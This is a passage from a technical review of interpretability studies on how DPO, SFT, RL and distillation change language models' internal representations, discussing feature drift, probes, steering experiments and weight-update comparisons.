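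### DPO barely changed the behaviour

The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that DPO may have left the charts unchanged because it had very little effect on the models' behavior. The sycophancy scores of the two SFT models differ by 0.316, while those of the two DPO models differ by 0.038. The DPO model trained to repeat itself did so slightly less than the one trained not to.

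The learning rate may explain this difference, because in the repetition runs it was 20 times lower for DPO (0.0000005) than for SFT (0.00001). A fair test would train a model with each method until both models' behaviour had changed equally, then compare the charts. Without such a test, we can't tell whether DPO preserves a chart or just hadn't moved it yet.

DPO's small displacement may be mostly noise. After six steps of DPO on sycophancy, the "up" and "down" models had the same reported overlap (0.9498), angle (9.06°) and probability of the sycophantic answer (0.3550). The two runs trained on opposite preferences, so the most likely explanation is that neither model had changed noticeably yet. If so, the measurement method gives an overlap of about 0.95 even for a model that has hardly changed, and the remaining 54 steps lowered it by only about 0.01.

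The repetition results support the same conclusion. The published overlaps and distances imply that the DPO charts were compared in 25 dimensions, and the overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 equal 24/25 and 23/25. Training would produce these values if it replaced one or two dimensions and left the others unchanged. This could happen if the probe dropped one or two neurons from its list when it was refitted to the trained model. A neuron near the cutoff can drop out after a tiny change, just as an edge could in the graphs of Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues don't report reruns with new seeds, which would show how often this happens.

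SFT's displacement is too large to dismiss in this way, but "rewriting" is a strong word for it. Wang and colleagues also measured how well the base model's chart separates examples of the behaviour from other examples in the trained model, compared with the trained model's own chart. After SFT, the old chart still did 94% as well for repetition, and 97% ("up") and 81% ("down") as well for sycophancy. If SFT had rebuilt the representation, in the sense defined at the start, an old probe should fail on the new model, but here it mostly works. The repetition figures are harder to interpret because the repetitive and normal texts came from different prompts, so a chart could separate them by topic or format.

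The evidence for reweighting, in which DPO changes behaviour by moving activations within the chart or changing the gain, is weaker still. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that DPO usually made only modest changes to the chart, the activations' positions within it and the gain. They acknowledge that their figures support preserved geometry more directly than any large shift in how the model uses it.

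### Six losses on the same answers

Nikolich and colleagues compared losses on a fixed set of mathematics solutions, all sampled from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained LoRA matrices in the attention layers only. Besides DPO, they used five losses:

- SFT on all the solutions
- rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which uses only the correct ones
- RIFT, which weights each solution by its reward
- DFT, which gives more weight to tokens that the model already finds probable
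- an offline version of GRPO, which works from the fixed solutions instead of new samples

Two methods can be compared by treating each one's weight changes as one long vector and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. SFT, RFT and RIFT changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97, so removing the wrong solutions or giving them less weight hardly affected the direction. DFT diverged more. Offline GRPO added a component of its own, mostly in the late layers. DPO's update was almost perpendicular to SFT's.

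They also tested whether the methods had reached the same kind of solution by mixing the weights of two trained models in varying proportions:

$$W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \alpha\,W_{\mathrm{DPO}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Two models lie in one basin if the loss stays low as their weights are interpolated from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. The loss stayed low between SFT and offline GRPO, but it rose in the middle between SFT and DPO. DPO also changed the activations most as measured by CKA, which fell sharply in the final layers for DPO but stayed close to 1 for most other methods.

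DPO was also the most accurate. It scored 93.5% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 87% to 88% for the other methods, and 30% on the 2026 AIME competition, compared with 3% to 10%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap there is about six to eight problems. The SFT group scored below the starting model on GSM8K, so at least part of DPO's advantage comes from not damaging a model that was already good at grade-school mathematics.

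DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, although the abstract describes the setup as "same data, same model, same everything". Nikolich and colleagues found that a tenfold change in learning rate changes both the direction and the size of the update. The lower learning rate may therefore partly explain why DPO's update has a distinctive direction.

The cosine between two LoRA updates also depends on their random initialization. LoRA writes each weight change as a product $BA$, in which $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero. Two runs of the same loss with different seeds had a low cosine because they started with different matrices $A$, even though the main directions in which they changed the layer's output agreed almost perfectly (0.99). A low cosine alone is therefore weak evidence that two losses change the model differently. The angle between the updates' subspaces is a better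 measure, and its median was about 7° between SFT and RFT and about 55° between SFT and DPO.

### Why the DPO update points elsewhere

The form of the DPO loss gives a reason to expect an unusual direction. For one pair, a step of DPO moves the weights along

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the direction that raises the probability of an answer fastest. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model have a lot in common, such as their layout, their notation and most of their sentences. Whatever raises the probability of these shared parts appears in both terms and cancels.

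Suppose a model has two weights. Training on the correct solution moves them along (10, 1), and training on the wrong one moves them along (10, −1), so the first weight controls the style the solutions share and the second controls correctness. SFT on both solutions moves along their average, (10, 0), and RFT moves along (10, 1), so the cosine between the SFT and RFT directions is 0.995. DPO moves along the difference, (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the SFT direction and has a cosine of only 0.10 with the RFT direction. The DPO step is also much shorter, as in Nikolich and colleagues' experiment.

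In the sycophancy runs, SFT on truthful answers raised the probability of the *sycophantic* answers from about 0.355 to 0.442, presumably because the two kinds of answer in the dataset share a similar style. DPO towards truthful answers lowered it slightly, to 0.342.

Cancellation can't fully explain why DPO's update differs so much from SFT's, though. Offline GRPO also makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, so the shared part should cancel there too, yet its update stayed much closer to SFT's. DPO's lower learning rate and frozen reference model could both contribute to the difference.

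### What could reconcile the results

The two studies' findings are compatible, even though their conclusions seem to differ. Wang and colleagues measured how far DPO moves a model from its starting point, while Nikolich and colleagues used cosines to measure whether DPO moves it in the same direction as SFT. A short step in a new direction gives both a high overlap with the base model and a low cosine with SFT.

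The fall in CKA conflicts with the charts because it suggests that DPO altered the activations a great deal. This may be partly because the two measurements cover different layers. The charts combine a few dozen neurons from many layers, whereas CKA fell only in the last few. A change there, just before the model outputs a token, could greatly affect CKA without affecting the selected neurons. A few outliers could also exaggerate the fall. Chen and colleagues found no effect of DPO on CKA beyond the variation between repeated runs, but they measured earlier layers after a much shorter training run.

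The runs also differ in task and trainable weights. The repetition runs updated every weight in the model, while the mathematics runs updated only the attention layers, so the MLP neurons' activity could change only through changes in their inputs.

The starting model probably matters most. At the same low learning rate, DPO had much more effect on repetition when it followed SFT. It lowered the probability of repetitive text from 0.920 to 0.596 in the "down" run, whereas DPO applied directly to the base model reached only 0.885. However, the text the model generated became more repetitive than after SFT alone. For sycophancy, DPO after SFT in the "up" direction made truthful answers extremely improbable, raising their perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step) from 11.7 to 1,485. DPO's effects are therefore not always small, and results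 from a base model may not hold for the usual sequence of SFT followed by DPO.

But Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed far fewer weights when the model had first gone through SFT on similar text. Training that changes fewer weights can evidently have a stronger effect on behaviour.

### Predicting what DPO will change

If DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, that difference should predict what the model will learn. Sun, Conmy and Engels tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They gave the model 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, such as goal orientation and sensitivity to trauma. Another language model graded the answers, and they used the results to rank 265 values at each stage of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

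To predict the second change, Sun and colleagues used the model as it was before DPO. They ran it on every pair in the preference dataset and subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the preferred one. They then calculated how far the average difference points along the direction $u_v$ of each value $v$:

$$s_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)\cdot u_v$$

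The directions came from example answers that favour or oppose each value. Across values, $s_v$ had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One percent of the dataset was enough for a similar prediction.

This fits the view that DPO mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already represents, since the prediction uses only directions from before training. But the evidence is indirect, because the method predicts behaviour and doesn't check whether the directions survived DPO. Sun and colleagues also got some predictive power from a separate text-embedding model without access to Olmo's activations, so part of the prediction comes from the content of the answers.

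The correlation is also weaker evidence than 265 separate predictions would be. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests after DPO. Many safety values rise and fall with refusal, so a method that detects only that the dataset discourages refusing would rank many of them correctly. When the team rewrote the questions so that refusals rarely came up, the changes in values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly.

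### Refusal after SFT and ORPO

Researchers have also used refusal to test whether preference training builds a different mechanism from SFT. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a relative of DPO, adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. One experiment trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 20,000 matched examples with SFT, with ORPO, and with SFT on answers that include a chain of reasoning.

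The comparison used each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. The two SFT versions share the same loss, so the text of the answers mattered more here than ORPO's preference penalty. This agrees with the weight studies, in which the source of the text often explained more than the training method did.

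The parts of the network that produce refusals varied too. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after SFT, whereas after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effect under all three methods. ORPO's effect on where refusals are computed therefore differed between models. ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss and DPO's does not, so the similarity between the ORPO and SFT directions doesn't show that DPO would produce a similar one.

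## Reinforcement learning followed checkpoint by checkpoint

To see when RL changed a feature, and whether it did so suddenly, researchers follow the feature through the checkpoints saved during training, because comparing only the first and last models can't show either. Following a feature is difficult because the features of separately trained SAEs or crosscoders don't correspond one to one. For pretraining checkpoints, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) dealt with this by starting each SAE from the previous one and training it further.

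But retraining an SAE moves its features even when the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, isolates this effect by retraining the SAE on an unchanged model. In one comparison, retraining alone seems to account for over 90% of the apparent drift between checkpoints.

### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem by using a single dictionary throughout. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, has five steps:

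1. Run every checkpoint on the same prompts and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything.
2. Pool the activations from all the checkpoints, subtract their mean and divide by their typical size.
3. Train one SAE on the pool. It has 12,288 features and keeps the 32 strongest for each activation.
4. Freeze the SAE and encode every checkpoint with it, so that each feature keeps the same direction throughout.
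5. Average each feature's strength over the prompts and subtract the starting value from the final one.

The result of the last step is the feature's drift:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

Here $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average strength of feature $f$ at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the final checkpoint. If a feature fires with strength 2 on 10% of prompts before training and on 13% afterwards, its average rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and its drift is 0.06.

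Because every checkpoint processes the same prompts, drift can't come from differences in the text the models generate. But changes can cancel out in the average, so a feature that becomes stronger on half the prompts and weaker by the same amount on the other half has no drift.

### Small changes, mostly near the output

About ten features changed substantially. The largest drift in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Du and colleagues conclude that RL makes a small edit near the model's output and leaves most of the representation alone.

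The absolute size of the drift is uncertain, because the study elsewhere lists drifts of up to 0.81 for individual features, more than 13 times the supposed maximum. The study doesn't explain the difference, which may come from scaling or from different training runs. Some of the rise towards the output is expected, because activations at layer 27 include changes from earlier layers, so a large drift there doesn't show that training mainly changed the last layers' weights.

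Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the total amplification occurred within the first 50 steps, although they call the change gradual. Their first checkpoint after the start was at step 50, so they could not see how most of the change unfolded. The learning rate also fell during training, which would by itself make later changes smaller.

By the end of training, the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the starting model and those active in the final model had fallen to 0.716. Du and colleagues describe this as a turnover of about 28%, but if both models have the same number of active features, training replaced only about 17% of them. They report no reruns with new seeds, so it is unclear how much of this change exceeds noise. However, they compared several datasets and RL algorithms. The drifts from different algorithms were all positively correlated, with an average rank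 correlation of 0.42, which suggests that some of the change is systematic.

To interpret the features, Du and colleagues looked at the generated tokens that activated each one most strongly. RL amplified features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the beginnings of reasoning steps and the symbols that mark off formulas, and weakened features that responded to units, things named in the problem and connecting text. In a mathematics model without instruction tuning, RL also weakened features for corrupted characters and long runs of blank lines, so part of its effect was to reduce malformed output.

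### Correct answers that the grader missed

The RL reward required a correct number inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags, so Du and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy requires both the correct number and the wrapper, and lenient accuracy requires only the correct number. In their example, a word problem whose answer is 7, the starting model reached 7 but left out the wrapper. The RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

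Next, they tested whether the amplified features cause this change. They added the features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27, multiplied by a dose $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

where $S$ is the set of amplified features and $d_f$ the direction of each.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
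| Before RL, steered with $\alpha = 10$ | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Before RL, steered with $\alpha = 20$ | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At a dose of 10, steering did at least as well as RL on all three measures. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean that 6 answers were correct under strict scoring before RL, 23 with steering and 21 after RL. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but none of these measures gives that figure, and on strict accuracy steering recovered about 114% of the gain.

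The test shows that the amplified features can produce the new format, but it provides little evidence about reasoning. Layer 27 is the last or next-to-last of the model's 28 layers, depending on whether the count starts at 0 or 1. Adding a direction there mostly raises the probability of certain tokens directly, because almost no computation remains before the output. Those tokens can then help the model, for example by starting a new step.

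Short RL runs elsewhere have had similar effects. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, a five-hour RL stage with a low learning rate mostly taught models the answer format. The average reward rose from 0.002 to 0.131 for the untrained base model, but stayed flat or fell for models that already answered in the right format.

### Signs of more than formatting

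Du and colleagues also restarted RL from a checkpoint where progress had seemed to stop and trained for another 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy was then 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in this evaluation, and 98.3% of answers had a wrapper. Because lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper, Du and colleagues interpret the gain as a modest improvement in reasoning.

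That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gain is 13 problems out of 120, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two scores were independent. Formatting can also still affect the lenient score. If an answer has neither a wrapper nor a box, the grader takes the last number, so a model that reaches the right answer and then keeps writing can still lose the point.

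Putting worked examples in the prompt tests how much of RL's gain the model can achieve without training. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model reached 61.4%. RL may have added more on the harder problems, but the examples may also have been poor ones for MATH-500, since they lowered the RL model's score there to 45.0%.

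Du and colleagues then searched for features involved in reasoning. They selected a small set that was active in the starting model's rare correct answers, responded more to difficult problems than to trivial ones, grew stronger on several benchmarks and dominated late in the answer. Removing this set from the RL model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets had almost no effect.

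However, adding the reasoning features to the starting model raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from RL in the same setup. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded in the starting model. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed vector can't supply.

A simpler possibility is that, near the output, such features just carry numbers that earlier layers have worked out. Without the features, the model still wrote orderly steps but got numbers and intermediate results wrong. If this explanation is right, removing the features would corrupt the arithmetic, but adding them couldn't help a model that hadn't calculated the right number.

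Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give stronger evidence that RL teaches more than formatting. They trained three small instruction-tuned models with GRPO to choose the best move in noughts and crosses. Even when forced to answer in the required format, the original models chose the best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained models.

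### Whether RL creates new features

A dictionary trained on all the checkpoints could in principle reveal a new feature, one that is inactive in the starting model and active later. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark with known target features to test this, but they report no results from it. Their reasoning features can't be used to find new features either, because they chose features that were already active in the starting model's correct answers, which excludes any feature that RL created.

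*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) claims that new features emerge. Its evidence comes from an SAE trained on layer 16 of a model at the end of RL, then frozen and applied to models trained on easy, medium or hard problems. Each feature's score measures how strongly and selectively it fires on words typical of reasoning. A feature counted as newly emerging under one difficulty if its score rose strongly there but not under the other two. There were 35 such features for hard problems, 5 for easy ones and 4 for medium ones.

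But a feature's score can rise without the feature being new. The definition doesn't require it to be absent at the start, so an old feature that begins to fire more often on words like "therefore" could qualify. The behaviour of the model trained on hard problems also fits poorly with a gain in reasoning. It scored 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for the model trained on all the data. Training on hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened features for surface details, such as the letters that name points in geometry. Some of the rewarded answers contained only a correct final number, with no reasoning.

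Nagar and Tan used probes for a more direct test. At a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after RL. The probe score for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, was 0.861 before RL and 0.856 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for symmetry between boards was 0.686 before and 0.684 after. RL greatly improved the model's play without making any of these properties easier to decode. It may have changed how the model uses its representations to choose moves, but they measured only the last token of the prompt and could have missed features that appear while the model reasons.

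A feature's average strength can change even when the representation is fixed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked 15 features at layer 12 during 20 GRPO updates on GSM8K. It held each answer's feature strengths constant, so the averages could change only if the model wrote different answers. It predicted these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads if it is associated with success. Here, a feature's average should rise if the feature is stronger in answers that RL makes more likely. The predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.98. The averages levelled off early, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

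*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined outputs from several model families and found that models first became reliable at routine steps, such as calculations, and later improved mainly by exploring different plans. This order fits Du and colleagues' finding that formatting changes first, but it doesn't show that the later gains required new features.

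### What one late layer can miss

Most of Du and colleagues' claims are based on one late layer of one small model. The model was already instruction-tuned, so RL didn't need to teach it to follow instructions, and the results may not hold for RL applied directly to a base model. The amplified features also marked formatting in 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, but the causal tests on those models were inconclusive.

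The dictionary also left more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained (52% in the starting model and 54% in the final one), and a change in that remainder would not show up as drift in any feature. The drift measurements use only the last token of the prompt, so they could miss features that the model uses halfway through a solution. When Du and colleagues trained different types of sparse dictionary, the most amplified directions matched only loosely across them, with a cosine of about 0.30. The general finding about formatting is therefore more secure than the identity of any one feature.

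The layer that changes most may depend on how the change is measured. In the noughts-and-crosses model, Nagar and Tan found the largest reorganisation around layer 12. They arranged the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together, and measured how well each property separated the boards along the main axis. The score for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316, while the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330.

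These figures may exaggerate the change, because t-SNE distorts distances and a property can move from one axis to the other without becoming less clear. Probes could still decode whose turn it was with perfect accuracy, which suggests that something like this happened.

To find where the model chooses its move, Nagar and Tan took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activation at the answer position from the model's run on one board into its run on the other. At layer 25, this made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. At layers 13, 17 and 21, it had no effect. They conclude that the model chooses its move in the late layers. But the intervention changed only the answer position, so earlier layers might still compute the move at the tokens that describe the board.

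### Stronger and more varied connections

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, seem to have found a much broader change. They treated the model as a network in which each attention or MLP block sends its output to later blocks, and estimated how much each connection matters. If a block adds the output $O$ to a later activation $H$, the importance of the connection is approximately

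$$I(O,H) \approx -\langle \nabla_H L,\ O\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_H L$ measures how the loss $L$ changes with small changes in $H$, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The result estimates how much the loss would rise if the connection were cut. Computing this estimate for every connection at once takes much less compute than removing the connections one by one.

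Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. In each pair, the second model had received further training with GRPO, PPO (an older RL algorithm) or DPO. They used mathematics problems that both models solved with answers of similar length, and computed the loss on each model's own answers. On the MATH benchmark, with the longest stretch of text available for each pair, activation intensity (the average size of the importance scores) rose by 7% and 24% in the two GRPO pairs and by 13% in the PPO pair, but fell by 4% in the DPO pair.

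They also found that after GRPO and PPO the scores were usually more diverse and less concentrated in a few connections. Concentration also fell after DPO in all 11 reported comparisons, by 9% to 18%, so their claim that DPO showed no stable pattern is true only of intensity and diversity.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's different results to its fixed set of answers. One pair of models isn't enough to establish this, because that pair also differs from the others in its starting model and data. The model was trained with iterative DPO, which usually means sampling new answers between rounds, so its set of answers may not have been fixed.

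These results don't necessarily conflict with a small drift in features, because a connection's importance depends on the later layers as well as on the block's output. Suppose the output is (2, 0) and the gradient changes from (0.10, 0) to (0.12, 0) during training. The importance then grows by 20% in magnitude, although the output hasn't changed. A change near the end of the network can alter gradients in all the earlier layers, so the small drift that Du and colleagues describe in the late layers could make connections throughout the model look stronger. The models were also scored on different text, which could change the scores even if the representations were the same. Separating these explanations would require scoring both models on identical answers and recording the blocks' outputs as well as the gradients.

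### Does RL extend what the base model can solve?

Researchers also disagree about whether RL lets a model solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more likely. They often measure this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64.

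Du and colleagues summarise a debate over whether RL extends the range of problems a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it doesn't, and that RL instead concentrates probability on solutions the base model can already produce. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied that prolonged RL does extend the range, while Dong and colleagues (2026) reported that RL can even narrow it. The question remained open in 2026.

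Du and colleagues' test supports the first view. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled 64 answers to each from the original model. It solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its answers were correct. But these problems were fairly easy for the model, so the test provides little evidence about problems it almost never solves. In the sample-difficulty study, models trained with RL on a single problem solved none of the hardest test problems, although training on one problem is hardly a fair test of prolonged RL.

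We could know exactly how RL affects pass@$k$ and still not know what it does to the representations. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the solution in about 2.8% of attempts, so it has an 84% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 97%, the model completes the solution 74% of the time. Under pass@64, the problem would probably count as one the base model could already solve, although RL might have improved the representation used at every step.

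Conversely, RL can seem to give a model a new ability when it has only strengthened features that were already there. If the base model gets each step right only half the time, it will probably fail all 64 attempts, but it could succeed once RL raises the reliability of each step to 90%.

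## How reasoning training uses what the base model has

A model tuned for reasoning checks intermediate results, stops with "Wait" and tries other approaches, sometimes for thousands of tokens. A base model rarely does this. A model can learn these behaviours through RL or by imitating the chains of thought of a stronger reasoning model, a form of SFT called distillation. Either way, training might create the mechanisms behind these behaviours or only teach the model when to use mechanisms it already had.

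### Steering a base model at chosen moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model by adding a few vectors to its base model. They studied nine pairs of models. RL alone had produced four of the reasoning models (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series), distillation from DeepSeek-R1 another four, and SFT followed by RL the ninth, QwQ-32B. For each pair they did the following:

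1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its chains of thought and trained a very small SAE on the averages. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. They had the base model read the same chains, found the tokens on which the two models' predictions disagreed, and labelled each with the strongest category.
3. For each category they trained one vector that, added to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through the layers, makes the reasoning model's next token more probable. A small network sets the strength.
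4. They let the base model write its own solutions. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they added the vector for the category active in the reasoning model at that point.

The base model's weights never change. The result is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

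Three of the pairs share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their scores on MATH500 were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

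Across three mathematics tests, steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens closed an average of 76% of the gap for the RL pairs. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the distilled pairs, but their results for those four pairs average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ is included. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

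The effect of steering depends on both the choice of category and the directions of the trained vectors. In two of the RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. So a frozen base model can do much of what the RL model does, provided that something else determines when to do it.

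That something else is the whole reasoning model, which runs alongside the base model and reads every token. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't convey the answer. But intervening on 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution means 60 interventions. Choosing among 15 vectors can convey up to 3.9 bits each time, or over 200 bits in total, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. General-purpose vectors are unlikely to encode an answer, but the reasoning model could still intervene whenever the base model is about to make a mistake, and choosing when to do so would involve a good deal of mathematical judgement.

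Steering also closed only about half of the gap for the two largest RL models on the harder tests. Part of steering's benefit may come from getting the base model to answer properly, since Du and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt could have a similar effect on easy problems. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could come from new mechanisms or from the limits of a method that allows only a handful of fixed vectors.

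*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) also gives evidence that the text a model writes matters. It tested QwQ on planning puzzles about stacking blocks, in which unfamiliar names replaced the usual ones. As QwQ worked through a puzzle, its representations of the renamed puzzles gradually became more alike. When QwQ's base model read the same chains of thought, its representations adapted in nearly the same way, but slightly more slowly. Here the base model could already form the representation, but it would not have written the long text that produces it.

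### A direction that only the distilled model acts on

Backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, allows a closer look at a single behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They collected 300 chains of thought from the distilled model, had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked, and ran both models over the same text. From each model they calculated a vector at layer 10:

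$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{backtracking follows}) - \mathrm{mean}(h)$$

The first average covers tokens about 8 to 13 places before the model backtracks, usually at the start of the previous sentence, so the vector can't simply represent the word "Wait".

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model while it generated text made it backtrack about as often as adding the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack when added in the same way. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74.

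The base model already distinguishes passages that lead to backtracking from those that don't, but its later layers don't use this distinction to trigger backtracking until after distillation. Ward and colleagues also checked that the base model's vector does not raise the probability of words like "wait" directly through the output matrix, so the later layers must convert it into backtracking.

The experiment doesn't show whether distillation built this connection or lowered a threshold. Suppose the log-odds of backtracking are the strength of the direction plus a constant, and steering adds 3. If the constant is −8 in the base model, steering raises the probability from 0.03% to 0.7%, a change too small to notice. If distillation raises the constant to −3, the same steering raises the probability from 5% to 50%, even though the connection is the same in both models. A better test would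 be to steer the base model halfway through a chain of thought, where "Wait" is already a plausible next word.

The result agrees with the steering experiments. For this same pair of models, Venhoff and colleagues closed almost none of the gap by adding vectors to the base model, even though they had trained the vectors for that purpose. Adding a vector in the right direction has little effect if the later layers don't respond to it.

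Still, the direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in a lot of text where no backtracking follows, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though the vector had a much larger effect. Ward and colleagues present their result as proof that such a representation exists in one base model, and it doesn't support a broader claim.

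### Features specific to distilled models

Reasoning training could reuse one direction and still create new features elsewhere. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for new features with crosscoders of 32,768 features, trained on the middle layer of three Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and their distilled versions. In each pair, the two models shared most features (an NRN near 0.5), and the number of features fell exponentially as the NRN approached either extreme. Some of the features most specific to the distilled models responded to self-correction and to checking a calculation. The paper doesn't report how many features were specific to the distilled models.

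To test causation, they zeroed features that fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had an NRN above 0.5. The distilled model's scores for those words dropped sharply, while the base model's hardly moved. Selecting features by NRN partly guarantees this result, because at an NRN of 0.9 a feature's vector is nine times as long in the distilled model as in the base model, so deleting the feature removes nine times as much. Minder and colleagues also later showed that the crosscoder loss used here can make shared features look specific to one model.

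The steering examples are more direct evidence. Adding one feature's vector made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", and adding another made its reasoning about a number sequence much shorter. These examples show that the features affect how long the model reasons, but they don't show that distillation created the features.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the change itself. In each layer they kept the base model's MLP and trained a sparse network $T_\ell$ to supply whatever distillation had added:

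$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{base}}_\ell(x) + T_\ell(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{distilled}}_\ell(x)$$

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. Everything outside the MLPs came from the distilled model. Without the added network, this mixture gave short answers and showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes to attention alone were not enough. With the network added, it gave answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain.

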